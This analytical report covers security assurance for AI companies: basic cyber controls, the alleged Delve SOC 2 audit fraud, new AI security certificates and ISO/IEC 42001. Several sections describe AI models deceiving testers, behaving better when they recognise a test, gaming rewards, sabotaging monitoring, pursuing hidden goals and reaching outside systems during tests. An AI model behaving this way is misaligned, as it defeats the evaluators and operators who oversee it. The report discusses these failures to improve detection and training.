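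Many threats to AI companies come from simple security gaps that basic controls can close. An outsider might reach model weights through an unpatched server or with a former employee's password that still works. An AI agent might have access to files that none of its tasks require. In 2026, misconfigured test environments left models connected to the internet, which an engineer can prevent by blocking outside connections and checking the block before every test. CESG's investigations suggest that basic controls are worth having even against capable attackers, who will use an easy route if there is one.

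The evidence for Cyber Essentials does not cover spies determined to steal a particular model. DSIT's evaluation states that the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks, and Such and colleagues excluded these from their study, along with insiders and phishing. An AI agent with a login is in an insider's position, so the 69% figure cannot be applied to it.

Prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules fall somewhere in between. A developer can and should test each new model against every published trick. But someone whose prompt stops working can easily reword it and try again.

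Basic controls are least suited to the problem of a model that deceives its testers. A supplier can patch a flaw in a web server, and the patch works on every copy. Nobody has a comparable fix for deception, and a method that catches it in one model may fail on the next, particularly if that model recognises the test. Access controls still limit the damage a model can do, whatever its reasons, but a company could run all five Cyber Essentials controls perfectly and learn nothing about whether its model is honest.

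Researchers could adapt Such and colleagues' method to measure how much of AI security is ready for a checklist. They would take a random sample of recorded AI incidents and have two people independently judge whether a short list of controls would have stopped each one. The result would overstate the controls' effectiveness, as the original did, because the sample could include only failures that somebody had noticed.

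## Security reports for software suppliers: the Delve affair

A British firm can show its customers a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers five controls that the government chose. A software company selling to large American businesses usually has to show a SOC 2 report instead, in which an accountant gives an opinion on controls that the company itself has listed. In March 2026, anonymous customers accused Delve, a start-up that helped companies get SOC 2 reports, of producing hundreds of them from a template that already contained the auditor's conclusions. Delve denies the accusation.

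### What the accountant signs

System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports date from 2011 and follow standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether a system processes data correctly. The AICPA writes the criteria for each subject. The supplier decides which subjects to include, describes its system and lists the controls it uses to meet the criteria. Its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate. An independent accounting firm, which the supplier chooses and pays, then designs tests of the controls and reports the results.

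A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed as of a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. If a company promises to close a departing employee's accounts within a day, the auditor preparing a Type I report checks that the company has a workable procedure. For a Type II report, the auditor also picks some people who left during the period and checks when their accounts were closed.

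Companies often advertise that they are "SOC 2 compliant", but auditors do not use that term in SOC 2 examinations. They give an opinion and list any exceptions, and the customer has to decide whether the exceptions matter.

Large customers ask for the report because they buy software from more suppliers than they could inspect, and one audit can serve all of a supplier's customers. A start-up may be unable to close a big contract without the report, so it wants one quickly. Dozens of companies now sell software to speed up the process. The better tools connect to a supplier's systems and collect evidence automatically, so the supplier doesn't have to send the auditor folders of screenshots. Most of these companies are not accounting firms, so some refer clients to auditors.

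These referrals worried accountants well before the Delve affair. Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* relayed a 2023 warning that an auditor can face a "self-review threat" when it relies on evidence from a tool vendor it does business with. In February 2026, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some high-volume providers were identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with those providers, but anyone with five of their reports could check his claim.

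### What Delve's customers alleged

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). The main account of what followed is *Delve* (2026) by DeepDelver, the pseudonym of a former client who worked with other clients. DeepDelver recalls a sales call in which Delve promised that its technology would cut preparation from hundreds of hours to ten hours.

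In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients learned by email that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports was open to the public. Kaushik replied that the email's claims about the audits were false and blamed human error for exposing the spreadsheet. Copies of the drafts were already circulating by then.

The leak contained 494 draft SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type II. DeepDelver's text search found one particular sentence about scanning devices in 493 of the drafts. Later accounts often state the allegation more broadly, as 493 of 494 reports being nearly identical. Shared sentences prove little by themselves, since companies commonly start from a template when they describe their security. A few of the 494 were test documents, with strings such as "sdf" in place of a company's name.

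The auditor's test results are harder to explain. Some controls operate only after a particular event, so an auditor cannot test them if that event never occurs. But all 259 Type II drafts listed the same four controls as untestable, for the same reasons.

| Control | Reason given in all 259 drafts |
|---|---|
| Documenting security incidents | No incidents reported |
| Announcing changes to key roles | No significant changes |
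| Holding cyber insurance | No cyber incidents reported |
| Deleting a departing customer's data | No customer left |

The insurance entry makes no sense, because an auditor can ask to see a policy whether or not anyone has attacked the company. The entry about security incidents could be true, as DeepDelver partly concedes. If each company had a 99% chance of getting through a three-month period without reporting an incident, all 259 would do so about 7% of the time ($0.99^{259} \approx 0.07$). The last entry is much less believable, because if each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 1 in 590,000.

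DeepDelver compared these drafts with final reports that clients had put online and found the same wording with an auditor's digital signature added, which suggests that the auditors had not rewritten them. Some drafts also contained the tests and a favourable conclusion before the client had supplied a description of its company. If so, someone had written the auditor's opinion before the auditor could have known what the client did.

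DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied false evidence. The platform offered pre-written minutes of board meetings, and DeepDelver's employer adopted a set for a meeting that never took place. DeepDelver says Delve also recorded training and background checks for employees who had completed neither.

### Delve's reply, and what has happened since

Delve says it only runs an automation platform and that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. It attributes the similarities to standard templates and says customers can choose their own auditors, according to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a summary by the security research firm IANS. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selective screenshots. They also promised free re-audits, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold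 fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*.

Templates could explain why companies' descriptions of themselves look alike, but not why test results are identical, since the auditor has to produce those separately for each client. Pointing to the auditors' signatures is a weak defence, because the auditors are alleged to have signed what Delve had written. It also fits poorly with Kaushik's December email, in which he personally assured clients that they were "in compliance", a judgment that Delve now says belongs to the auditors.

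Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Kocalar described the split as "parting ways".

WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software and uses the affair to promote it, reports that a class action naming Delve was filed in federal court in California on 21 April. A month later, Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, still described the allegations as unproven. Neither source reports a finding by a court or regulator.

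Chio writes that companies which assess suppliers' risks now want independent verification before they rely on a report that came through Delve. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, three of Delve's better-known clients, announced moves to rival platforms, but changing platforms does not make an old report more reliable. AICPA rules restrict SOC 2 reports to specified readers, so outsiders cannot easily count how many clients have obtained a new audit.

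### The link to LiteLLM

In the same month that DeepDelver published the allegations, attackers compromised LiteLLM, software that lets developers use many AI models through one interface. One criticism of Delve listed in *Delve Technologies*, a company profile on the jobs website Simplify, is that LiteLLM left Delve for a competitor, Vanta, after a malware incident.

This is weak evidence that LiteLLM was a client, and no evidence that a false audit let the attackers in. To establish the second claim, an investigator would need to show that the report covered the route the attackers took, that an honest auditor would have found the weakness, and that LiteLLM would have fixed it in time.

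The headline of Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* blames a "fraudulent compliance startup" for a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, but the same steps are missing from this claim. The class action the article describes was filed against Mercor on 1 April and accuses Mercor itself of neglecting basic security.

### Who could have caught it

If the allegations are true, the client's managers had the earliest chance to stop a false report, because they had to sign for its accuracy. DeepDelver's employer knew its policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway, because nobody had time to spend a week rewriting them. Delve's software later used those policies to answer a customer's security questionnaire, falsely stating that the company had paid testers to spend 200 hours trying to break in, and the company kept quiet. This admission makes DeepDelver's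 account more credible because it embarrasses the author's own employer.

The auditor should have been the main safeguard. A strict auditor usually risks losing one client, but an auditor who depends on a platform for referrals could lose hundreds at once. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients went through one of two audit firms. A director of one of them offered DeepDelver a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for under $2,000 in total. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work across both audits. Card-industry scanners have a similar conflict of interest because merchants pay them, and proposed independence rules for AI auditors try to address this kind of conflict.

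Accounting firms must have their work peer reviewed by other accountants, but only once every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). A new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols (Pearlman, *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*), so a firm working quickly could sign hundreds of reports before anyone checked one. Even then, a reviewer who opened a single file could easily miss the copying, because a template may look normal until the reviewer compares it with a second copy.

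A large customer with several Delve clients among its suppliers could have made that comparison. DeepDelver found that quite a few customers never looked at the report. Others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's employer lost several deals while it struggled to answer. Customers could sometimes have spotted a problem just by reading the report. According to DeepDelver, one client's report listed all five SOC 2 categories as covered, although the auditor's tests covered only security.

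### Fraud and ordinary box-ticking

None of this shows that honest audits crowd out security work. A fake audit takes up very little of a security team's week, so the team with 40 hours in the earlier example would still have almost all of them for investigations, but its records would be as bad as before. The harm is that customers trust a supplier nobody has checked, and the supplier doesn't learn about its weaknesses.

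Even a company that prepares honestly can spend part of its time badly. DeepDelver estimates that each employee spent about two hours on Delve's tasks, split evenly between securing a laptop, starting a background check, writing a performance evaluation and completing training. At a company of 100 people, that would be 200 hours, including 50 on securing laptops, which is plainly useful, and 50 on performance evaluations, which do much less for security.

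The boundary between decoupling and fraud is not always clear. A company that adopts a generic policy and then ignores it is decoupling, in Meyer and Rowan's sense, and may not intend to deceive anyone. This becomes fraud when someone tells a customer or an auditor that a control exists, knowing it does not.

Fraud can also damage honest auditing by driving down its price. If customers accept a hollow report as readily as a careful one, suppliers have little reason to pay for the careful one. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that mid-sized accounting firms faced intense pressure on fees. Cheap audits may therefore crowd out thorough ones, even if auditing in general does not displace security work.

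### The case for SOC 2

Most SOC 2 reports may well be honest. In *The Delve Scandal*, an article from the law firm Jackson Lewis, Lazzarotti (2026) suspects that conduct like that alleged against Delve is not the norm, but accepts that nobody can tell how widespread it is. Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, has a milder complaint about the wider market. He says some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms without applying their own judgment (*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Journal of Accountancy).

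A stronger argument for SOC 2 is that preparing for an honest report can improve a young company's security. A start-up with ten employees may not list who can open its customers' data until an auditor asks. Linton says companies that care about security treat an auditor's findings as a chance to improve. This is plausible, and Cyber Essentials did lead one large business to discover hundreds of ageing machines that nobody was monitoring. But Linton offers no figures on whether companies with SOC 2 reports suffer fewer breaches. DeepDelver's employer already had its report, and began to do the work properly only when customers asked for proof.

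Oversight has tightened since the affair. In April 2026, the AICPA published guidance on auditors' business ties with tool vendors. According to Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), the guidance requires auditors to keep control of an examination's scope, timing, evidence and conclusions. In May, the AICPA warned peer reviewers about identical reports and tests, which it treats as a breach of professional standards. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly fast work, may now select several engagements, often about five, and compare them.

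Checking five files would catch a firm that copies every report, but would probably miss one that copies only occasionally. If one report in ten came from a shared template, a random sample of five would include at least two copies only about 8% of the time. A program could compare every report a firm had issued, much as DeepDelver searched the leaked drafts.

There is less evidence that customers have become more careful. Chio says they are checking Delve's reports, but he runs a company that sells supplier-risk software and stands to gain if they do. Under the AICPA's new checks, the supplier still chooses and pays its auditor. Large customers have the bargaining power to change that for their most important suppliers by naming the audit firms they will accept or paying for a surprise test of a few controls themselves.

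## The first AI security certificates and the jobs that ask for them

People who protect AI systems can now earn individual certificates, mostly from organisations that already certify cybersecurity staff. ISACA launched Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) in August 2025, and CompTIA followed with SecAI+ in February 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for cloud security, sells a certificate called Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE). ISC2, which runs the CISSP, scheduled a pilot of an AI exam for December 2026 and hopes to open it to candidates in early 2027.

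### Who can take the exams, and what they cost

SecAI+ and TAISE have no entry requirements. On its official *SecAI+* page for candidates, CompTIA recommends three to four years of experience in IT and at least two years of hands-on security work.

AAISM candidates must hold the CISM or the CISSP. ISACA's *AAISM Brochure 2025* (2025) also calls for "some experience" with AI systems, but the formal conditions in ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?* do not include it.

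ISC2's conditions are looser for outsiders but still favour security staff. Poireault (2026) reports in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* that candidates need four years of paid work in cybersecurity or AI, at least two of them in cybersecurity. Anyone who holds one of six existing ISC2 certificates, including the CISSP, can skip the experience requirement, even if they have never worked on an AI system. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, said in Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) that the exam could also appeal to AI professionals. However, many of them would first have to work in security for two years.

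The AAISM exam costs $459 for ISACA members and $599 for others, according to Destination Certification's *AAISM Certification Cost*, and those who pass pay $50 to apply for the certificate. For a non-member who had to pass the CISSP first, the two exams and the application would cost $1,398. TAISE costs $795, which covers a course and two attempts at the exam.

### What the exams cover

| Certificate | Format | Pass mark | Content |
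|---|---|---|---|
| SecAI+ | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes | 600 on a scale of 100 to 900 | Securing AI systems 40%, using AI in security work 24%, governance and compliance 19%, basic concepts 17% |
| AAISM | 90 questions in 150 minutes | 450 on a scale that ends at 800 | Technologies and controls 38%, governance 31%, risk management 31% |
| TAISE | 60 questions in 120 minutes | 80% | Ten modules, 10% each |
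| ISC2's AI exam | In pilot | In pilot | Six subject areas |

AAISM's pass mark comes from *The Advanced in AI Security Management Certification Explained*, a guide by Training Camp, which sells exam preparation. ISC2's six areas are basic concepts, governance and ethics, data and model security, architecture and access, operations and incident response, and threats and testing.

The weight an exam gives each topic matters because a certificate's title can suggest more than the exam covers. Nearly a quarter of SecAI+ is about using AI as a tool, for example to summarise incidents or scan code, which is useful but has little to do with protecting a model. AAISM gives 62% of its marks to governance and risk management, which suits the managers it is meant for.

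The gap is widest for TAISE, whose holders can call themselves AI safety experts. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*, the exam has six questions on each of its ten modules, and candidates need 48 correct answers out of 60 to pass. "Introduction to AI Security and Safety" is the only module with "safety" in its title. Unless the organisers also set a minimum for each module, a candidate could miss all six of its questions and all six in "AI Model Lifecycle and Threat Taxonomy" and still pass, though few will do exactly that.

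Candidates also have little time to think. SecAI+ allows about a minute per question, AAISM a minute and 40 seconds, and TAISE two minutes. SecAI+ includes performance-based questions, in which candidates carry out a task instead of choosing an answer. Even so, an exam at this pace is a poor test of safety depth, though it can check whether someone knows that an AI agent should have its own login.

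### Six failures, checked against the outlines

The table below compares six failures that worry AI researchers with the outlines of two exams, as one way to see how far the exams cover alignment-relevant risk. The outlines are the objectives published by CompTIA (2025) and the 22 job tasks and other headings that ISACA lists for AAISM. Neither outline names any of the six failures, so the last two columns give the closest entry in each.

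| Failure | Example | SecAI+ | AAISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving testers | A model hides a broken rule from the people evaluating it | Model evaluation | Testing of AI solutions |
| Recognising tests | A model behaves better because it has worked out that it is in a test | Model evaluation | Testing of AI solutions |
| Gaming a reward | A model in training earns a high score by tampering with the program that grades it | Reinforcement learning | Model training and validation |
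| Reckless pursuit of a task | An agent breaks into another system to finish its job | Excessive agency | Human oversight of inputs and outputs |
| Sabotage of safety work | A model asked to write monitoring software leaves a gap in it | Guardrail testing | Security controls and monitoring |
| Hidden objectives | A model pursues a goal that it conceals from its developers | Explainability | Explainability |

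Most of these matches are loose. For example, CompTIA lists reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, among five training techniques. A candidate could define it correctly without knowing that models sometimes get the reward in ways their developers didn't intend.

The best match is "excessive agency", the security term for an AI system having more permissions, tools or freedom to act than its job requires. CompTIA pairs it with sensible safeguards, including least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access it needs. Applying that rule properly would limit the damage from a reckless or deceptive agent, even if no one knew which it was.

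But CompTIA puts excessive agency in a list of 21 attacks, under an objective about analysing "the evidence of an attack". The list also includes hallucinations, which are false statements a model produces without any attacker, and overreliance, which is a mistake by the user. CompTIA evidently wanted to cover failures that have no human adversary, but it listed them as attacks. This matters because an analyst who looks only for an intruder may close an investigation when there isn't one.

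In the outlines of several AI certificate exams, "alignment" refers to meeting business needs, not to whether a model does what its developers intend. The word appears once in the SecAI+ objectives, in "Alignment with corporate objectives". The first job task ISACA lists for AAISM is to define roles that "align with business objectives". GIAC, the exam body affiliated with the SANS Institute, includes "aligning foundational models for custom business requirements" among the subjects of an exam on AI platforms. ISACA's AI risk exam similarly has a heading on organisational processes and alignment.

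A search like this is a crude test, because CompTIA warns that its lists are not exhaustive and a question about deceptive models could still appear. CompTIA also expects candidates to know the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue that includes AI systems pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, and a good teacher could teach a lesson on that. But candidates with limited time study what the outline lists, and someone who has learned all 21 attacks has little reason to look further.

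The titles of TAISE's modules and ISC2's subject areas don't mention the six failures either. This omission is weaker evidence than the absence from CompTIA's detailed list, because a title as broad as "AI threats, testing and lifecycle management" could cover all of them.

### How a survey decides what is on the exam

CompTIA says it develops its exams from expert workshops and industry-wide surveys. ISC2 calls its version of this process a job task analysis. Typically, a panel of practitioners lists the tasks that make up a job, and a much larger group rates each task, usually by how often they do it and how much it matters. The exam body turns the ratings into weights, and volunteers write questions to fit them.

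Without a survey, examiners could test whatever interested them, and candidates could fail for not knowing things the job never requires. An employer who rejects applicants because of an exam also needs some evidence that the exam relates to the work.

The method can leave rare tasks out of the exam, even when everyone who does them considers them essential. Suppose 10,000 practitioners rate tasks from 0 (never do it) to 4 (essential). Managing access for AI agents averages 3. Only 50 of the practitioners have ever investigated whether a model was deceiving its testers. All 50 rate that task 4 and everyone else rates it 0, so it averages 0.02. If the exam body sets weights in proportion to the averages, access management gets 150 times as many questions, and an exam with 20 questions on access would have none on deception.

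A survey can reduce this problem by asking how much harm doing the task badly would cause. Practitioners who had never encountered a deceptive model might still rate that harm a 4. But people who know the subject would first have to put the task on the list, and later write an exam question with a defensible answer. The survey's respondents may not include many such people.

ISC2 recruited mainly from its own field. In July 2026, it invited cybersecurity professionals, including non-members, to help define the exam, and said it wanted the certificate to reflect "current professional practice". The process would examine how they apply established security principles to AI. In a separate appeal, ISC2 told CISSP holders who doubted that they knew enough about AI to help that they "almost certainly" did.

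About 10,000 volunteers answered the surveys, according to Poireault, and Beale described the exam as "built by cybersecurity professionals, for cybersecurity professionals". If few of the volunteers have studied how models misbehave, surveying more people from the same source would make the results more precise but wouldn't correct for that gap in expertise.

ISC2 could fix this cheaply by surveying a few hundred people from AI laboratories, evaluation groups and universities separately, publishing their ratings next to the main ones, and explaining any large differences. The two groups would probably agree on access control. Their disagreements would give ISC2 a list of risks that have not yet reached ordinary practice and that a survey of ordinary practice therefore leaves out.

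### What the December pilot can show

ISC2 looked for 3,000 volunteers to take the pilot exam. Casey Marks, its chief operating officer, said the pilot would help show whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly".

A pilot of this size is well suited to part of that. If the candidates with the highest overall scores keep getting a question wrong, the question is probably faulty, and ISC2 can remove it. ISC2 can also check whether two versions of the exam are equally hard, or whether one group of candidates does worse on a question for reasons unrelated to skill.

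Exam answers alone can't show whether high scorers are better at protecting AI systems. To test this, ISC2 could ask 200 of the 3,000 to secure a small test network containing an AI agent, then have an independent team try to get the agent out. If high scorers did no better than low scorers, employers should know before they start requiring the certificate. The study would be small compared with a survey of 10,000 people, and it would provide the kind of evidence that has been missing for the CISSP since the 1990s.

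### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

The exam bodies can reasonably answer the complaint about the six failures by pointing out that most people who take these exams will work for banks, hospitals and shops that buy AI products. ISACA introduced AAISM as proof that a security professional can "implement enterprise AI solutions" and manage the risks. A hospital's security manager can't change how a supplier trained its model or look inside it for hidden objectives, but can control which patient records the model can open, so that is probably a good focus for an exam.

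This answer works for gaming a reward and sabotage of safety work, which mostly concern developers. It is less convincing for recklessness, because any company that gives an agent a login and a difficult task takes on some of that risk. It also doesn't work for models that recognise tests, because ISACA expects AAISM holders to verify the security of AI products from outside suppliers, whose evidence will often include test results. A manager who doesn't know that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test will trust a clean result too much. One exam question on each of these subjects would be enough to tell candidates that the problems exist.

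The issuers can also point out that they revise their exams, as ISC2 does every three years. When ISC2 updated the outline of its entry-level exam in 2026, it gave governance and risk their own subject area, worth 17.3% of the exam, and cut basic security principles from 26% to 24%.

CompTIA expects to retire the current version of SecAI+ about three years after its launch, which would be early 2029. It updates individual questions sooner, but bases them on the existing objectives. When asked whether AAISM would keep up with advances in AI, ISACA answered that its exams focus on "core knowledge that will remain relevant for the foreseeable future", but added that its experts follow changes in the field. That policy is sound for access control, but applying it to deceptive models would mean waiting until researchers agree on the core knowledge, and a certificate holder could go years without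 hearing of the problem.

Some of the omissions are excusable, because CompTIA's objectives date from 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which models under test reached real outside systems. ISC2 will have less of an excuse if its final exam ignores such behaviour, because it began its surveys in July 2026 and can still change the exam after the pilot.

ISC2's existing exams come a little closer to the subject than its rivals' AI exams. Its April 2026 guidance explains where AI fits into nine certificates. For the CISSP, it includes AI systems that might gain unauthorised access to data "during its learning or execution phase". For a certificate for hands-on administrators, it mentions investigations in which an AI was "either the target or the perpetrator", though this could also describe an AI used by a criminal.

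The CISSP outline took effect in April 2024, and two years later ISC2 wrote the guidance explaining how AI fits under the existing headings. Axios reports that ISC2 added AI questions to all nine of its exams in 2025, but neither source gives the number, so a CISSP holder might have answered several questions about badly behaved AI systems or none.

### Breaking into an AI system to pass

OffSec, the company behind the OSCP, offers a much more demanding exam. Its *Advanced AI Red Teaming* describes OSAI+, a supervised 24-hour test in which candidates break into a simulated company that uses AI. They attack its agents, data pipelines and the machines that run its models, and document what they find. The course and exam cost at least $1,749, and OffSec expects the course to take 50 to 100 hours.

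GIAC uses shorter practical exams. Its AI Platform Security exam has 54 questions, a two-hour limit and a pass mark of 65% (Korinchak, 2026, *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role*). Candidates work on virtual machines with real tools and code. GIAC's exam for people who test AI applications by attacking them will go on general sale in February 2027.

Not every practical exam with "AI" in its title is about securing AI. GIAC's outline for its Offensive AI Analyst exam covers phishing emails, deepfakes and malware made with AI. People who test ordinary networks need to know how criminals use these tools, but a manager hiring someone to protect a model could easily assume the certificate covers that work.

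OSAI+ is closer to a test of safety depth than any of the four exams in the table, because candidates have to find a way into a system, not just recognise the name of an attack. But they are still attacking an AI system, whereas in the six failures the danger comes from the model itself.

A practical exam could reverse those roles. Examiners would train a small model to pursue a hidden goal, then give candidates a day with the model, its training data and its logs. Candidates would have to identify the goal and show their evidence. The examiners would know the right answer because they had planted the goal. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed by accident. A pass would therefore show that a candidate could find a planted goal, but only suggest that they might find an accidental one.

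Such an exam would also be expensive, because the examiners would need a new model for each sitting. That cost may be acceptable for a few hundred specialists a year, but it would be far too high for the tens of thousands of people who only need to configure an AI product safely. SecAI+ is probably a better use of money for them.

### What job adverts ask for

The best available count of certificates in job adverts covers privacy, a neighbouring field. For *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected 2,254 American adverts from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept the 1,143 whose titles and descriptions both concerned privacy work, and searched their text for 15 recognised certificates.

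| Certificate | Subject | Mentions | As a share of 1,143 adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPP | Privacy law and practice | 373 | 33% |
| CIPM | Managing privacy programmes | 251 | 22% |
| CIPT | Privacy technology | 169 | 15% |
| CISSP | General security | 145 | 13% |
| CISM | Security management | 70 | 6% |
| AIGP | AI governance | 16 | 1% |

About 583 of the adverts (51%) mentioned artificial intelligence, but the AI governance certificate, AIGP, appeared only 16 times. Even if all 16 mentions were in that group, fewer than 3% of the adverts that mentioned AI named the certificate. Across the whole sample, employers named the CISSP nine times as often as the AIGP.

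One reason is that employers often added AI to jobs that already existed. Yener and colleagues found titles such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance", and only 68 titles contained "AI". An employer who extends an old job may reuse the old advert and its list of certificates. If AI security develops in the same way, the CISSP could become the usual entry requirement without anyone deciding that it was the right one.

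The study can't show whether that is happening. It covered privacy jobs, which attract lawyers as well as engineers. The researchers stopped collecting adverts in the month AAISM went on sale and half a year before SecAI+ did, so a low count for either would have been meaningless. Their program also counted words without separating "required" from "preferred", and they did not measure the accuracy of its matches. Adverts also don't show whom employers hired.

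Within those limits, the study suggests that more employers care about experience than about any single certificate. About 82% of the adverts specified an amount of experience and 73% mentioned a degree, while no certificate appeared in more than a third. Years of experience are still a rough measure, since someone can spend six years in a job without investigating anything difficult.

Recruiters disagree about how much certificates matter. In Axios' *Employers warn cyber job seekers away from certification "alphabet soup"* (2022), many managers saw no value in an applicant with a long string of them. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *You're Hired! The Truth About Certifications in Cybersecurity Careers*, David Gadd, who runs a cybersecurity recruitment agency, says companies increasingly use certificates as barriers to entry because they have so many applicants. He adds that large companies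 often leave the first selection to software that searches CVs for the required words.

Both can be right, because the manager sees only the applications that the software lets through. A manager may not care about certificates and still interview nobody without one. This makes it hard to detect from inside a company whether certificates are crowding out depth in hiring. To check whether the filter is removing good people, the manager would have to ask the personnel department for a random sample of rejected applications and read them, which takes a morning.

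### Who writes the job description

Employers have few agreed descriptions of AI security work to copy. The main public vocabulary for American security jobs is NIST's NICE framework, which has included AI security as a competency area since 2024. Its definition covers protecting AI from attack, containing it where people use it, and dealing with the threat from an AI that itself has malicious intent. That last part goes further than either CompTIA's or ISACA's outline. An exam body that started its task list from this definition would have to ask practitioners about misbehaving models, even if few of them had encountered one.

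A job advert needs more detail than a definition of a few lines. Beale says a bank describes these jobs very differently from a hospital. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2 announced the coalition in October 2026 to help. The coalition plans to give employers toolkits for describing jobs, hiring and training, and to make them available to everyone. The first is due by spring 2027. The coalition will not write new standards.

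This could be useful, particularly to small employers who would otherwise copy a competitor's advert. It also gives ISC2 influence over demand for its own product, because the toolkits and the exam should appear within months of each other. Beale expects the certificate to be "part of that answer". Poireault's list of the people Beale hopes to bring together includes personnel managers, security chiefs, large employers of cybersecurity staff, standards bodies and governments, but not AI researchers.

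When the toolkits appear, they will be easy to judge by whether they list the tasks a certificate is evidence for and what an employer should accept from an applicant who doesn't have it. SecAI+ might be reasonable evidence that an applicant can configure access to a purchased chatbot, but no existing certificate is reasonable evidence that they can test whether a model deceives its evaluators. An advert that required one for that kind of testing would turn away qualified people for no benefit.

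It would also help to know what leading AI laboratories and the British government's AISI ask for when they hire people to secure and test the most capable models, because a count of privacy adverts doesn't cover those jobs. Researchers could apply Yener and colleagues' method to every security, safety and evaluation job these organisations advertise over six months. They should separate required certificates from preferred ones, and count how often employers ask for published research, code or past investigations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an earlier brief, *U.S. Demand for AI Certifications*, that there was little data on who completes AI certificates and what happens to them afterwards, and there is still little for the new security exams.

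For now, an employer who needs safety depth can get better evidence from an interview than from a certificate. The interviewer can ask applicants to describe a failure they found that nobody had told them to look for, how they noticed it and what they ruled out. Someone who understands models has to judge the answers, which is difficult for a company making its first hire in the field. Such a company could pay an outside researcher to sit in on the interviews, which would probably cost less than training one employee for OSAI+.

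## Standards for organisations: ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code compared

A bank that buys access to a large model can't interview everyone who built it, so it has to rely on standards for the whole organisation. Two of the best known have very different requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its work on AI. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires developers to test the model itself and to examine risks that include loss of control.

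### What Anthropic's certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems, chooses controls, checks whether staff apply them and corrects what goes wrong. An outside auditor then reads the policies and risk assessments, interviews staff and samples records. A company that passes has shown that it has procedures and follows them.

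ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum score for models. It has to suit a hospital with one chatbot as well as a company that trains its own models, and no single test of model behaviour would make sense for both.

In January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it was one of the first leading AI laboratories to gain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Schellman, an audit firm accredited by a national board, issued the certificate. The announcement describes the scope only as "our AI management system", so customers have to read the certificate, available through Anthropic's Trust Center, to find out which products or offices it covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates its entry for the certificate to October 2025.

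Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of its system. Schellman's certificate supports the claim that Anthropic has a process for this checking. It doesn't show that Schellman checked Claude's behaviour itself, so it isn't evidence of how a Claude model will act. Claude models reached real outside systems during tests in 2026, but that doesn't show that Schellman was wrong, because a company can have an orderly process for finding failures and still have failures.

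### Counting the gaps in voluntary frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary too, and sorts the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST has since begun adapting its cybersecurity controls to AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a matrix of AI controls that suppliers can use to assess themselves.

Many organisations use general AI frameworks as security guides. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) examines how well that works. It uses a version of the method that Stevens and colleagues had applied to the payment card standard. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's framework, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They rated each security concern by likelihood and severity. Four industry experts then spent about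 65 minutes each reviewing a subset of the concerns, and a concern was kept if at least three of them accepted it.

The researchers counted 136 concerns. They also published a "compliance-security gap" for each document, defined as the share of its concerns rated high or extremely high. The last column below shows that share as calculated from the counts in their detailed results.

| Document | Concerns | Extremely high | High | Medium | Low | Published gap | Gap from the counts |
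|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 19 | 30 | 26 | 3 | 69% | 63% |
| British toolkit | 30 | 3 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 80% | 63% |
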